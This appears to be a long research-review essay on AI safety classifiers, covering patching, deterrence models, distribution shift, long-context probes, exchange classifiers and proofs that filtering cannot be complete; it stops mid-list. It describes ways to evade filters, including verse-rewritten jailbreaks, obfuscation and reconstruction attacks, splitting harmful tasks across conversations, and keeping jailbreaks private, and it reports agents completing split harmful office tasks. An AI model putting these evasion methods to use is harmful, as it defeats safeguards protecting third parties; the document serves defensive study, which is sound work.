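Researchers usually test a defence that stays the same while the attacker adapts. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) says deployed defences are typically static too, and retain no information from the attacks they have blocked or missed. In its tests, an adaptive attack that succeeded 50% of the time against an unprotected agent still succeeded 40% and 35% of the time against two such defences.

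A developer can, however, retrain a classifier overnight without telling anyone, so an attacker halfway through a search may find that a promising approach has stopped working.

Peng and colleagues tested how much a filter can learn from a single example of an attack. They took one successful attack from each of six kinds of jailbreak and had a language model write up to 1,000 variations on each. They then retrained an input filter on the variations together with harmless prompts. On average, this cut the success rate of new attacks of the same six kinds by a factor of more than 240. For modified versions that the filter had not seen, such as the same trick with a different code, it cut the success rate by a factor of more than 15. Without the variations, the retrained filter let through about 12% of all the test attacks, compared with 1.3% with them.

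This is strong evidence that a developer doesn't have to patch attacks one wording at a time. But the test wasn't adaptive, because Peng and colleagues chose the modified attacks in advance and nobody attacked the retrained filter to look for new gaps. They also assumed that the developer would notice jailbreaks after they succeeded, which may be the hardest part.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, updates a small filter that it sells to businesses. AI agents write the training data, check it and retrain the filter, which adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours with about two hours of human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over. Several of the researchers worked for Sangfor, so these figures aren't independent.

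A classifier update begins only after staff confirm a threat and have at least 30 examples of it. A jailbreak that thousands of people copy from a forum will soon produce that many, but someone who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it five times may never trigger an update.

Whether a developer who keeps patching eventually wins depends on how many different attacks there are. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a result for the simplest case. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and that in each round of testing the developer has at least a chance ε of finding any particular attack that still works. Suppose also that the developer fixes every attack it finds before the next round, and that no fix ever comes undone. Then the chance that any attack still works after t rounds is at most

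N(1 − ε)ᵗ.

With a million attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, that is under 4% after 1,700 rounds.

Defenders can fix attacks far faster when each fix covers a whole family of them. If 10,000 attacks fall into 100 equal families and a tester finds one attack at random per round, fixing them all one at a time takes about 98,000 rounds on average, while fixing a whole family at a time takes about 520. Results from Peng and colleagues suggest that retraining can sometimes fix a whole family at once.

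These assumptions may not hold. An attack that testers cannot find never gets fixed, and retraining a model can undo earlier fixes. The number of attacks may also be unlimited in practice, since models accept increasingly long inputs and use more and more tools. Majumdar and Chavan show that when the set of attacks keeps growing, the developer can eventually fix each attack and still always have others left to fix.

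### Sharing an attack and keeping it secret

A successful attack is valuable because it can be reused, but it may not work every time or on every model. Jain and colleagues took 62 contests that the attacker had won and replayed the exact inputs three times against each of the three models. The attacks succeeded in 67% of replays against the model they had originally beaten and in 12% against the other two. They also transferred unevenly between models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A shared jailbreak is therefore most useful against the system its finder was attacking, at least until the developer changes that system.

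*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay on Substack, argues that jailbreaks lose value with use because developers can more easily discover and patch them. An attacker with a good jailbreak therefore has to choose between using it widely for a short time and using it narrowly for longer. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Spokesman-Review, reports that people spread some jailbreaks across the internet and keep others private so that AI companies won't patch them first.

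Publishing an attack doesn't guarantee that the developer will fix the flaw. According to the same article, the security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user presented the attack as an authorised test. LayerX told Anthropic, and weeks later the method still worked. Blocking it might also have stopped companies from doing legitimate tests of their own networks.

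Reuse therefore favours the attacker most when the jailbreak is private, or when the developer can't block it without blocking too much else. Widely shared jailbreaks help many more people, but they also give the developer the most examples to train on.

### Security as a cost

One way to account for this is to define a filter's security as the minimum money, time and risk of getting caught that an attacker must accept to get the help they want. A filter is secure against a particular attacker if that total exceeds what the help is worth to them. A filter that takes $5,000 of work to beat is good enough against a fraudster who hopes to make $500, but useless against a government.

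By contrast, Nasr and colleagues count a filter as broken if any attacker can beat it. They make an exception for defences such as encryption, where an attack needs more computing power than anyone has, but not for a defence that a cluster of processors could beat in 24 hours. This seems like the right standard for calling something secure, but it doesn't help a developer choose between filters that can all be beaten.

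Majumdar and Chavan work out when an attacker would do better not to try. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding, so the attacker moves second. The attacker and the developer race to find the same gap. The attacker chooses an amount of effort a, at a cost of c per unit, and each unit finds the gap at rate r. The developer finds and closes it at rate m. If the attacker gets there first, the jailbreak is worth v per day until the developer repairs the filter, which happens at rate μ. The attacker's expected profit is

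(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

The fraction is the chance that the attacker wins the race, and v/μ is what winning is worth on average. The best choice of a is zero whenever

mμ ≥ vr/c.

In an example with invented numbers, a jailbreak is worth $1,000 a day, a unit of effort costs $10, and each unit finds the gap at a rate of 0.01 per day, so vr/c is 1. The developer takes ten days on average to find a gap, so m is 0.1. If repairs take a day, μ is 1 and the product mμ is 0.1. The attacker's best plan then finds the gap first 68% of the time. If repairs take 2.4 hours, μ is 10 and the product is 1, so searching no longer pays, even though the developer is no better at finding gaps.

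Fast repair deters only attackers who need the jailbreak to keep working, such as a gang that uses a model every day to write malicious software. If a single answer is worth $1,000 and the attacker gets it at once, μ drops out of the calculation. The developer then has to find gaps within a day on average, ten times faster than before. Peng and colleagues identified the same limit for patching, and it applies to some of the most serious harms these filters are meant to prevent.

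Majumdar and Chavan also show that if finding gaps is expensive enough, a developer that minimises its own total costs will spend less than deterrence requires and accept some successful attacks. Most of the harm from a weapon would fall on other people, so a developer that counts only its own losses would probably spend too little.

The model is purely theoretical, and using it would require real estimates of what attackers spend. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to use such estimates. A developer has a red team attack its safeguards, estimates how much effort evasion takes, and enters the result in an "uplift model", which calculates how much misuse the extra effort would prevent. Testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes testing them separately and combining the results.

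Any such estimate is likely to be too high, because a red team finds one way in and somebody else may find an easier one. It also measures only the effort of the first person who succeeds. Until the developer patches the filter, other people can copy the jailbreak with almost no effort.

An attacker's alternatives also limit how much work a filter can create for them. The Spokesman-Review reports that people can now strip the safeguards from open models with very little effort. If an open model can give the same help, a filter on a commercial model can't make that help harder to get than it is from the open one. A filter therefore adds the most protection where the commercial model can do something harmful that no open model can.

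## Distribution shift in attack phrasing

A filter learns from labelled examples and then judges text that isn't among them. It usually does well when the new text resembles the examples, but an attacker can choose text that doesn't.

Distribution shift means that P(x, y), the frequency of a text x with the correct label y in the training data, differs from Q(x, y), the frequency of the same pair in use. Since P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), the difference can lie in which texts people send, in which label is correct for a given text, or in both.

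### Drift, policy changes and deliberate shift

In ordinary drift, the texts change but the labelling rule doesn't. People raise new topics, hold longer conversations and find new uses for a chatbot. A filter trained on short questions may later have to classify entire code repositories.

When a policy changes, the correct label for the same text can change too. When Anthropic narrowed what Fable 5's biology filter blocks, some forbidden prompts became allowed. The rules can also expand. Ming and colleagues describe a bank that noticed Sangfor's filter letting through requests for help with gambling, a category missing from the filter's training data. The filter caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests before it was retrained. Some guard models (another name for safety classifiers) specialise in judging text against a policy. *UniGuard* (2026) compares its own model with two of these,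 PolicyGuard and DynaGuard. Because not all guard models use the same categories, it has to convert some models' labels to "safe" and "unsafe" before comparing them.

In a deliberate shift, Q depends on the filter, because the attacker looks for text that the filter gets wrong. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful prompts in ordinary prose and 60% of those in some unusual format. If drift raises the format's share of harmful prompts from 1% to 2%, the overall miss rate rises from about 1.6% to 2.2%. An attacker who discovers the format will use it for every prompt, and 60% of those prompts will get through.

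Drift and policy changes can expose a classifier's weak spots only by chance. Attackers find them even if they know nothing about the classifier, because they change wordings that are blocked and keep ones that get through.

Developers can look for shift by measuring how far new text lies from the training data. Sangfor's system turns each conversation x into a list of numbers φ(x) and computes its average distance from the ten nearest training examples x′:

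s(x) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))],

where cos equals 1 if two lists point in the same direction. The system keeps the conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data's own scores, groups similar ones together and sends any group of 30 or more to staff. This is a sensible way to find a new topic that many customers raise. It is much less likely to find an attacker who sends a handful of prompts, or one whose prompts look like everyone else's.

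### Surface features and meaning

If a request has ten places where any of three phrasings would work, it can be written in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways. By comparison, Sangfor's original filter had about 200,000 training examples for all topics combined.

Swapping one synonym for another usually makes little difference to how a language model represents a sentence, so a filter doesn't need training examples of every wording. Changes that affect the whole text are harder for a filter to handle. The main ones are changes in style (a story or a poem instead of a plain question), language (including rare languages and archaic forms of common ones) and length (a short request inside a very long document).

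Training can also teach a filter the wrong thing. Suppose c is 1 if a text has harmful content and s is 1 if it has the blunt, instruction-like style of known attacks. In the training data, every harmful text has both and every harmless text has neither. The filter computes

score = a·c + b·s

and blocks anything above 0.5. The weights a = 1, b = 0 classify the training data perfectly, and so do a = 0, b = 1. Nothing in the data favours the version that looks at content. The version that looks at style will miss a harmful request in a new style, and will block a harmless request in the old one.

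*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that show both errors. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal states of seven open models, each time using one set of harmful prompts and one set of ordinary instructions. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on other prompts from the same sets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar harmful sets.

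To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the prompts with something innocent but keep the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless questions. When GPT-4o then rephrased the questions from two of the sets, the classifiers flagged at most 17%. They also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill (close) a Python process.

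This is strong evidence that these classifiers relied on sentence patterns and vocabulary. It is weaker evidence about commercial filters, because each classifier was trained on only one kind of harmful prompt and one kind of harmless prompt, with no harmless examples that looked like attacks. Anthropic lists permitted content in its written rules partly to supply such examples.

### Tests on unseen prompts

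*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found that more varied training data doesn't remove the problem. The study used linear probes and 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts. Researchers usually train on some prompts from every dataset and test on the rest. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, instead trained on 17 datasets and tested on the 18th, leaving out a different one each time.

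He measured performance by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For probes on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. The drop for the four models in the main comparison ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

The AUC of 0.912 hides large differences between datasets. The Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in one unfamiliar dataset and 43% in another. A probe on a small Qwen model caught none of the attacks in the first dataset. A developer couldn't have predicted these differences from the usual test.

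One likely reason is that datasets are easy to recognise. A simple classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, and most of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right. To find features that worked in this way, Fomin compared each feature's weight wⱼ in the full classifier with its weight wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ after leaving out dataset i:

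rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

A value near 1 means that the feature matters whichever datasets are present. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 fell to half their weight or less when a dataset was missing, and one that had seemed to separate attacks from harmless prompts well kept only 3% of its weight.

However, switching those 14 features off changed the AUC by only about 0.001, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. He also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, and the best improved overall accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

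Off-the-shelf guard models seem to have the same weakness, although the best-known figures need cautious interpretation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts, most of which placed a request in a business, research or similar setting. Accuracy fell from 91% on the public prompts to 34% on the new ones for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, and from 51% to 25% for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B.

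About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a filter that lets nearly everything through would score better on the public set even if it were equally bad at spotting harm in both. This difference in mix explains most or all of the LlamaGuard result. Young's totals imply that LlamaGuard caught about 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. Qwen3Guard did get worse, catching about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones.

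Young suspects some models were trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. Some of the new prompts are also ambiguous. In one, the sender claims to work for a vendor and asks about the process for getting into a database. A filter with no other context could reasonably allow that. Part of the drop may therefore come from disagreement over what counts as harmful, rather than from unfamiliar phrasing.

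### Longer inputs

Developers have a better remedy for variation in length than for any other kind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind team built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on very long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. The team made the long attacks by adding a harmful request to a large quantity of ordinary code.

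The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. If a 100-token harmful request is in a 900,000-token prompt, it contributes only one part in 9,000 to the average. This probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

An alternative is to use the highest score of any token, which padding can't dilute, but a longer prompt then gives the probe more chances to make a mistake. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of an accidental high score, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. One probe that used maximums caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

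The team's chosen probe is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages:

score = maxₜ (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t.

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is the learned weight given to that token. The full probe has ten sets of these weights. A harmful passage keeps its score however long the prompt is, and a single odd token has less effect.

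The table shows error rates for several of the classifiers. For the "story attacks" in the last column, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as part of a narrative.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Story attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Attention probe (learned weights for tokens) | 10% | 88% | 0% | 43% |
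| Attention probe with long training data | 9% | 1% | 1% | 36% |
| Probe, highest single-token scores | 10% | 0% | 82% | 39% |
| Chosen probe, ten-token windows | 9% | 3% | 1% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 9% | 6% | 0.7% | 21% |

Training on long prompts worked about as well as the new design, but required 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The results apply only to cyber misuse and to filters that read prompts. Many of the differences between the better probes are within the margin of error, but the drop in missed long attacks, from 99% to 3%, is far too large to be explained that way.

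The same design hardly helped against the story attacks. Kramár and colleagues could fix the length problem because they knew what the shift would look like and why averaging failed, but they had no comparable account of how a story affects a probe's scores. They conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and the story attacks were not very adaptive, since Gemini wrote each one in a single try with no feedback. An earlier, more complicated version that did use feedback wasn't significantly better. The probe with the lowest miss rate on story attacks, 4%, also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts, so much of its success came from flagging many prompts, whether harmful or not.

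Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of story attacks, half the chosen probe's miss rate. A full language model probably handles unfamiliar phrasing better because it was trained on so many kinds of text, but Flash still missed story attacks more than twice as often as plain requests. Model size seems to matter too, because the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks.

### Style and language

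A change of style can also affect filters that check answers. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote answers in several styles, with almost no effect on how people judged them. When the answers were written as stories, the share of harmful ones missed rose by 24 percentage points for one classifier, 20 for Google's ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard, another open filter. LlamaGuard instead wrongly flagged slightly more of the harmless stories. Bullet points made all four classifiers a little more accurate.

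*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how style affects eight safety classifiers. It added fixed text before or after 600 answers and left the answers themselves unchanged, since rewriting them might have changed their content slightly. Text presenting the answer as educational got 12.3% of the harmful answers past Meta's Llama Guard 4 but had no effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Changes of tone that added no new claim flipped at most 2.1% of verdicts. Most of the classifiers' verdicts barely changed, so sensitivity to style is a fault of particular models and not inherent to filters.

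The most widely reported result about style concerns language models' refusals. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) sent 20 handwritten poems, each containing a harmful request, to 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the attempts produced an unsafe answer. They then used a language model to turn 1,200 standard harmful prompts into verse, and these succeeded about 43% of the time. They made one attempt per prompt, with no follow-up.

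The converted prompts are better evidence than the poems, because each has a prose original to compare it with and nobody selected them for being effective. Verse clearly raised the success rate, but the paper's abstract gives an increase of up to 18 times and its introduction up to three times. Its definition of "unsafe" is also broad enough to include an answer that goes along with a harmful request.

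Bisconti and colleagues used each provider's default settings, so some requests may have passed through a filter as well as the model. But the study did not mainly test separate classifiers, and its results don't show how often one would have caught the poems. A model that accepts a request in verse may answer it in plain prose, which would not be an unusual style for an output classifier. An attacker who wanted to exploit the weakness measured in *Know Thy Judge* would need to change the style of the answer too.

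Language causes a similar problem, and it can affect the remedy as well as the filter. Sangfor's automated system handled all but one of the 15 new threats it faced. It failed on an attack in a language with little written material to learn from. The models that write the system's training examples are weak in such languages, so the examples were poor, and staff took over after two failed attempts.

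### Training on more varied examples

Synthetic data made from written rules covers the harms and exceptions that the rules describe, but only in the phrasings that the generating model produces. Anthropic's first classifiers, which were trained on such data, blocked most of the jailbreaks in the company's tests. Because those jailbreaks were also machine-generated, the result is better evidence that the classifiers can stop new examples of familiar attacks than that they can stop unfamiliar kinds.

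The harmless half of the data may matter just as much. Sangfor's filter originally caught 97% of harmful requests that used role-play, but also flagged 67% of harmless role-play. It had apparently learned to treat role-play itself as a sign of harm. Ming and colleagues retrained it on harmful and harmless examples in the same form, and it then caught 98% of the harmful requests and flagged under 2% of the harmless ones. In the earlier formula, the harmless examples had s = 1 and c = 0, so a filter could no longer do well by relying only on style.

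Augmentation, such as translating or paraphrasing existing examples, directly covers the transformations that the developer applies. Two of the probe studies offer some indirect evidence that variety helps beyond those. Both used Llama 3.1 8B and tested on the same two sets of harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues' probes, trained on a single harmful dataset, caught at most 29% of one set and 42% of the other. Fomin's probes, trained on all the remaining datasets, caught 43% and 91%. The comparison is rough because the methods differed in other ways, but more variety seems to help a good deal without being enough.

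### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training puts the search for attacks inside the training process. Using V(q) as before for all the wordings that would get harmful question q answered, the developer looks for filter weights θ that minimise

E_q[max L(f_θ(x), 1)] + E_h[L(f_θ(h), 0)].

The maximum runs over every x in V(q), h stands for a harmless prompt, and L is the penalty for a wrong score. The first term is large if any wording of a harmful question gets a low score. The second keeps the filter from blocking everything. In practice, an attack program finds wordings that fool the current filter, the developer trains on them, and the two steps repeat. Unlike augmentation, which applies the same transformations regardless of which wordings the filter already catches, adversarial training targets the filter's current weaknesses.

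Using a program to search for new attack wordings is the defense that best matches a deliberate shift, but it covers only the wordings the program can find. Developers of image classifiers can define the allowed changes by their distance from the original image. With text, the program needs a reliable judge of whether a new wording still gets harmful help, or it will exploit the judge's mistakes. Kramár and colleagues had this problem when they used an automated search to improve their attacks. Some early runs produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, and the scoring program counted the missing response as a success.

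There is little direct evidence on how well adversarial training generalises for safety classifiers. The Gemini team kept story attacks out of its training data, so its results don't show what training on them would have achieved. Fomin tried domain-adversarial training, which despite its name involves no attacks and instead discourages a classifier from recognising which dataset an example came from. He found no version that was both better and stable. In the closest result for language models, Nasr and colleagues tested a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, and it stopped nearly all fixed attacks but hardly any adaptive ones. Training against a stronger attack program could still work better, but a developer would need to test the finished filter against a different attacker from the one used in training.

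Sangfor's system generates about 4,000 examples of a new threat, keeps all those that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about, and discards some of the easy ones. For gambling, training on 2,740 examples chosen this way worked slightly better than training on all 4,000. But the system only chooses from examples written beforehand, and it doesn't search for new mistakes after retraining.

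### Retraining on new attacks

Fast retraining doesn't require the developer to predict the shift. After someone finds an attack that works, the developer adds examples of it to the training data. Peng and colleagues found that this protected against both the original attacks and modified versions of them, with only a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests.

Sangfor tested every version of its filter on threats it hadn't yet trained on, so its records show how far such protection extends. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The company retrained on the threats in the order shown.

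| Threat | Original filter | After training on earlier threats | After training on this threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese phrasing | 73 | – | 97 |
| False claims about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Role-play | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Mathematical notation | 58 | 69 | 97 |

Training on one threat raised the filter's score on the next by only 3 to 11 points, and training on that next threat then raised the score to at least 97. Within a kind of attack, the filter seems to have learned to handle versions it wasn't trained on. The company reproduced versions of the three phrasing attacks from published research and never used them for training. The final filter scored between 92 and 97 on these, compared with 71 to 82 for the original filter.

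The company ran these tests itself, and nobody searched for wordings that would beat the retrained filter. The results still suggest that a filter can learn a new kind of phrasing quickly and thoroughly once its developer has examples. But the first attacker to use another new kind would face a filter only slightly better at catching it than the original.

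## Missing context and divided requests

Retraining helps when a text contains signs of harm that the filter hasn't learned to recognise. Sometimes the text contains no signs of harm, because the harm depends on something the filter doesn't read, such as who is asking, what the prompt said or what the same person asked yesterday.

Suppose 1,000 people send exactly the same question and one of them intends harm. A filter that reads only the question has to treat all 1,000 alike. It can block everyone or no one, however many examples it trained on. In general, write x for the text the filter reads, and let h = 1 if answering would contribute to harm. Even a filter that estimates P(h = 1 | x) perfectly makes errors at a rate of at least

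E[min(P(h = 1 | x), P(h = 0 | x))],

where E is the average over the texts people send. More training can bring a filter closer to this limit. To lower the limit itself, the developer has to give the filter more to read.

### Who is asking, and what for

Companies hire specialists to break into their own networks and find the weaknesses, and those specialists need much the same help as a criminal. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories:

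- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as testing a network by breaking into it, are everyday work for security professionals but could do a lot of harm.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, tend to help defenders more.
- Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws, offer almost no chance of abuse.

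Anthropic explains that legitimate and harmful cases of high-risk dual use differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier can't check either from the text, and a user can claim to have permission, as LayerX did when it tested Claude. Fable 5's classifiers therefore aim to block the whole category until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to users it knows are legitimate.

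Verifying users' identities would help the developer judge their intent, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem of dual-use knowledge. An honest researcher may publish what they learned from the model, and somebody else may misuse it. The developer has to judge whether the information does more good than harm across everyone who might get it.

Anthropic wants Fable 5 to look for software flaws that other widely available models can also find, because defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about them. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other models can't. Whether a request should be allowed therefore depends on what competing models can do, which isn't in the request and can change whenever a competitor releases a new model.

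*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes real cases in which the individual requests revealed little about the user's intent. People applying for remote jobs under false identities used language models to write cover letters and answer interview questions, as honest applicants do. A man who set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

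### Answers that need their prompts

An answer of "Yes, the second one" could be about anything, and the output classifier in Anthropic's 2025 system never saw the prompt.

Suppose two prompts, A and B, and two answers, 1 and 2, all look harmless alone. The pairs A1 and B2 are harmless, while A2 and B1 are harmful. To allow both harmless pairs, the input filter has to allow A and B, and the output filter has to allow 1 and 2, so the harmful pairs get through too. Training can't fix this, but a single filter that reads the prompt and answer together can tell the pairs apart.

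Cunningham and colleagues retested the older design and found it vulnerable to two broad kinds of attack. Reconstruction attacks spread harmful material over several parts of a longer, mostly harmless text and have the model reassemble it. Obfuscation attacks have the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that nobody could interpret it without the prompt. These attacks tend to make the model's answers worse, but by widely varying amounts.

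Anthropic moved to exchange classifiers because they address both weaknesses. A disguised answer is easier to interpret when read with the instructions that produced it. Reconstruction attacks may get past a check of the prompt but often become detectable once the model starts to answer, because the reassembled text tends to resemble the codes that input classifiers learn to block. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input classifier worked well as an exchange classifier without special training.

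Red-teamers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt in the new system. Some of the improvement may have come from the exchange classifier's size. It used a larger model than the old output classifier, which made the system about 50% more expensive to run. But even a very large output classifier can't interpret an answer if the information needed to understand it is in the prompt.

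### Splitting a task into harmless pieces

Maya's husband is planning a surprise party for her. He has told the family's AI assistant to keep it secret, and a filter blocks any exchange that mentions it. In three separate chats, Maya asks about the babysitter, her sister's train and the shopping list. The assistant tells her that the babysitter is coming on Saturday evening, that the train arrives that afternoon and that the list includes 40 candles. The filter allows all three answers because none of them mentions a party, but Maya works out from them that there is one.

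Splitting a request across separate chats like this is called decomposition. Training the filter to block questions about shopping lists would make the assistant less useful, and Maya could ask something else instead. To detect the attack, the filter would need to read all three chats together, but an exchange classifier reads only one conversation.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe the general case. They write a forbidden text w as

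w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where each piece e is permitted and S is the structure that fits the pieces together. The attacker gets the pieces from the model in separate conversations and assembles them. This works only if the attacker knows the structure, or can learn it, and knows which pieces to ask for. In the extreme case the pieces are single letters, which are no help to anyone who doesn't already know the text. Maya could work out what the candles meant because it was her birthday, but a stranger with the same three answers might not have.

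Attackers already split up real tasks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers divided a cyberattack into subtasks for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Agents are models that can act through tools such as databases and messaging systems.

Kothamasu and colleagues tested how well splitting works by giving seven agents 253 harmful office tasks, including falsifying audit records and tampering with invoices. Each agent attempted every task first as a single request and then as separate instructions, six on average. The researchers cleared the conversation after each instruction, so the agent had no access to the earlier ones.

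Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused between 88% and 96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split into pieces, these agents refused at least one piece in only 6% to 17% of cases. They fully completed at most 3% of the whole tasks, compared with 43% to 68% of the split ones. The seventh agent, a smaller open model, refused only 24% of the whole tasks. When agents failed to complete a split task, they had usually made a mistake rather than refused.

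Kothamasu and colleagues also showed the pieces one at a time to three guard models, which labelled about 97% of them harmless. Human labels for 150 of the pieces matched the guard models' labels 95% to 99% of the time. The guard models were therefore mostly correct, and better training on single instructions would have made little difference. However, they read only the instructions, and the agents' actions might have revealed more.

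Brown and colleagues tested whether splitting a request also helps an attacker get expert knowledge. They used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and weak models usually get wrong. In their attack, a weak model with no safeguards splits a question into parts, a strong model answers the parts, and the weak model works out the final answer. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly. The decomposition figures are for an improved version of the attack, in which the researchers trained the weak model to split questions well.

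| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four other jailbreaks | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |

Decomposition clearly beat the other jailbreaks on o3 and GPT-5, roughly matched them on GPT-4o and the two Claude models, and did somewhat worse on o3-mini and Gemini. Its biggest advantage was against GPT-5, the hardest model to break with the other jailbreaks. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions when asked directly but 48% of the pieces. Decomposition may therefore become the more attractive attack as models and filters get better at judging single messages.

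The benchmark probably overstates how much the strong model contributes. Some correct answers will have been lucky guesses, and the researchers kept only questions that weak models got wrong, which makes a weak model look worse on its own than it is. Splitting questions also lowered accuracy when the strong model was willing to answer directly, so an attacker has no reason to split a request unless a direct one would fail.

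### What the impossibility proofs assume

Glukhov and colleagues argue that filtering is a computer security problem and that better machine learning won't solve it. They support this with two theoretical results and the argument about splitting.

One of these results is about programs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can correctly judge every program by what it does. However, the theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. It also rules out only a filter that is always right. A filter that blocks every program it can't analyse could catch every harmful one, but it would also block many harmless ones.

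The other result is about filters that read only the model's answer. It has three premises:

1. The model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes to its answer.
2. If a text is forbidden, a transformed version of it is also forbidden for any user who can reverse the transformation.
3. The filter doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse.

For any permitted text s and any forbidden text y, some reversible transformation turns y into s, such as one that swaps the two and leaves every other text unchanged. The user might know this transformation, so s might be an encoding of y, and by premise 2 the filter has to forbid s. The same argument applies to every permitted text, so the filter has to forbid everything or allow everything.

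The proof is valid, but an attacker couldn't use that swap without already knowing y. A real attacker needs a transformation that works on an unknown answer, as encryption does, and a model that can carry it out accurately. Glukhov and colleagues say that language models often make mistakes at this task, but that tools for running code could fix that.

The result doesn't apply to exchange classifiers, because it assumes a filter that can't read the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that exchange classifiers would still be vulnerable to decomposition.

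In the worst case, splitting a request across many conversations defeats even a filter that permits only two answers. The model can use one to mean yes and the other to mean no, and enough yes-or-no answers can convey any text. At eight bits per character and one answer per conversation, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 conversations. The attack assumes that no filter blocks the prompts and that nobody notices the number of conversations.

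Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to study filters that have less computing power than the model they protect. Their main theorem is about prompt filters, and it assumes that:

1. The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings.
2. The filter has to let ordinary prompts through, and there are a great many different ones.
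3. Time-lock puzzles exist.
4. The model is of a special kind that solves puzzles concealed in its prompts and obeys the instructions inside.

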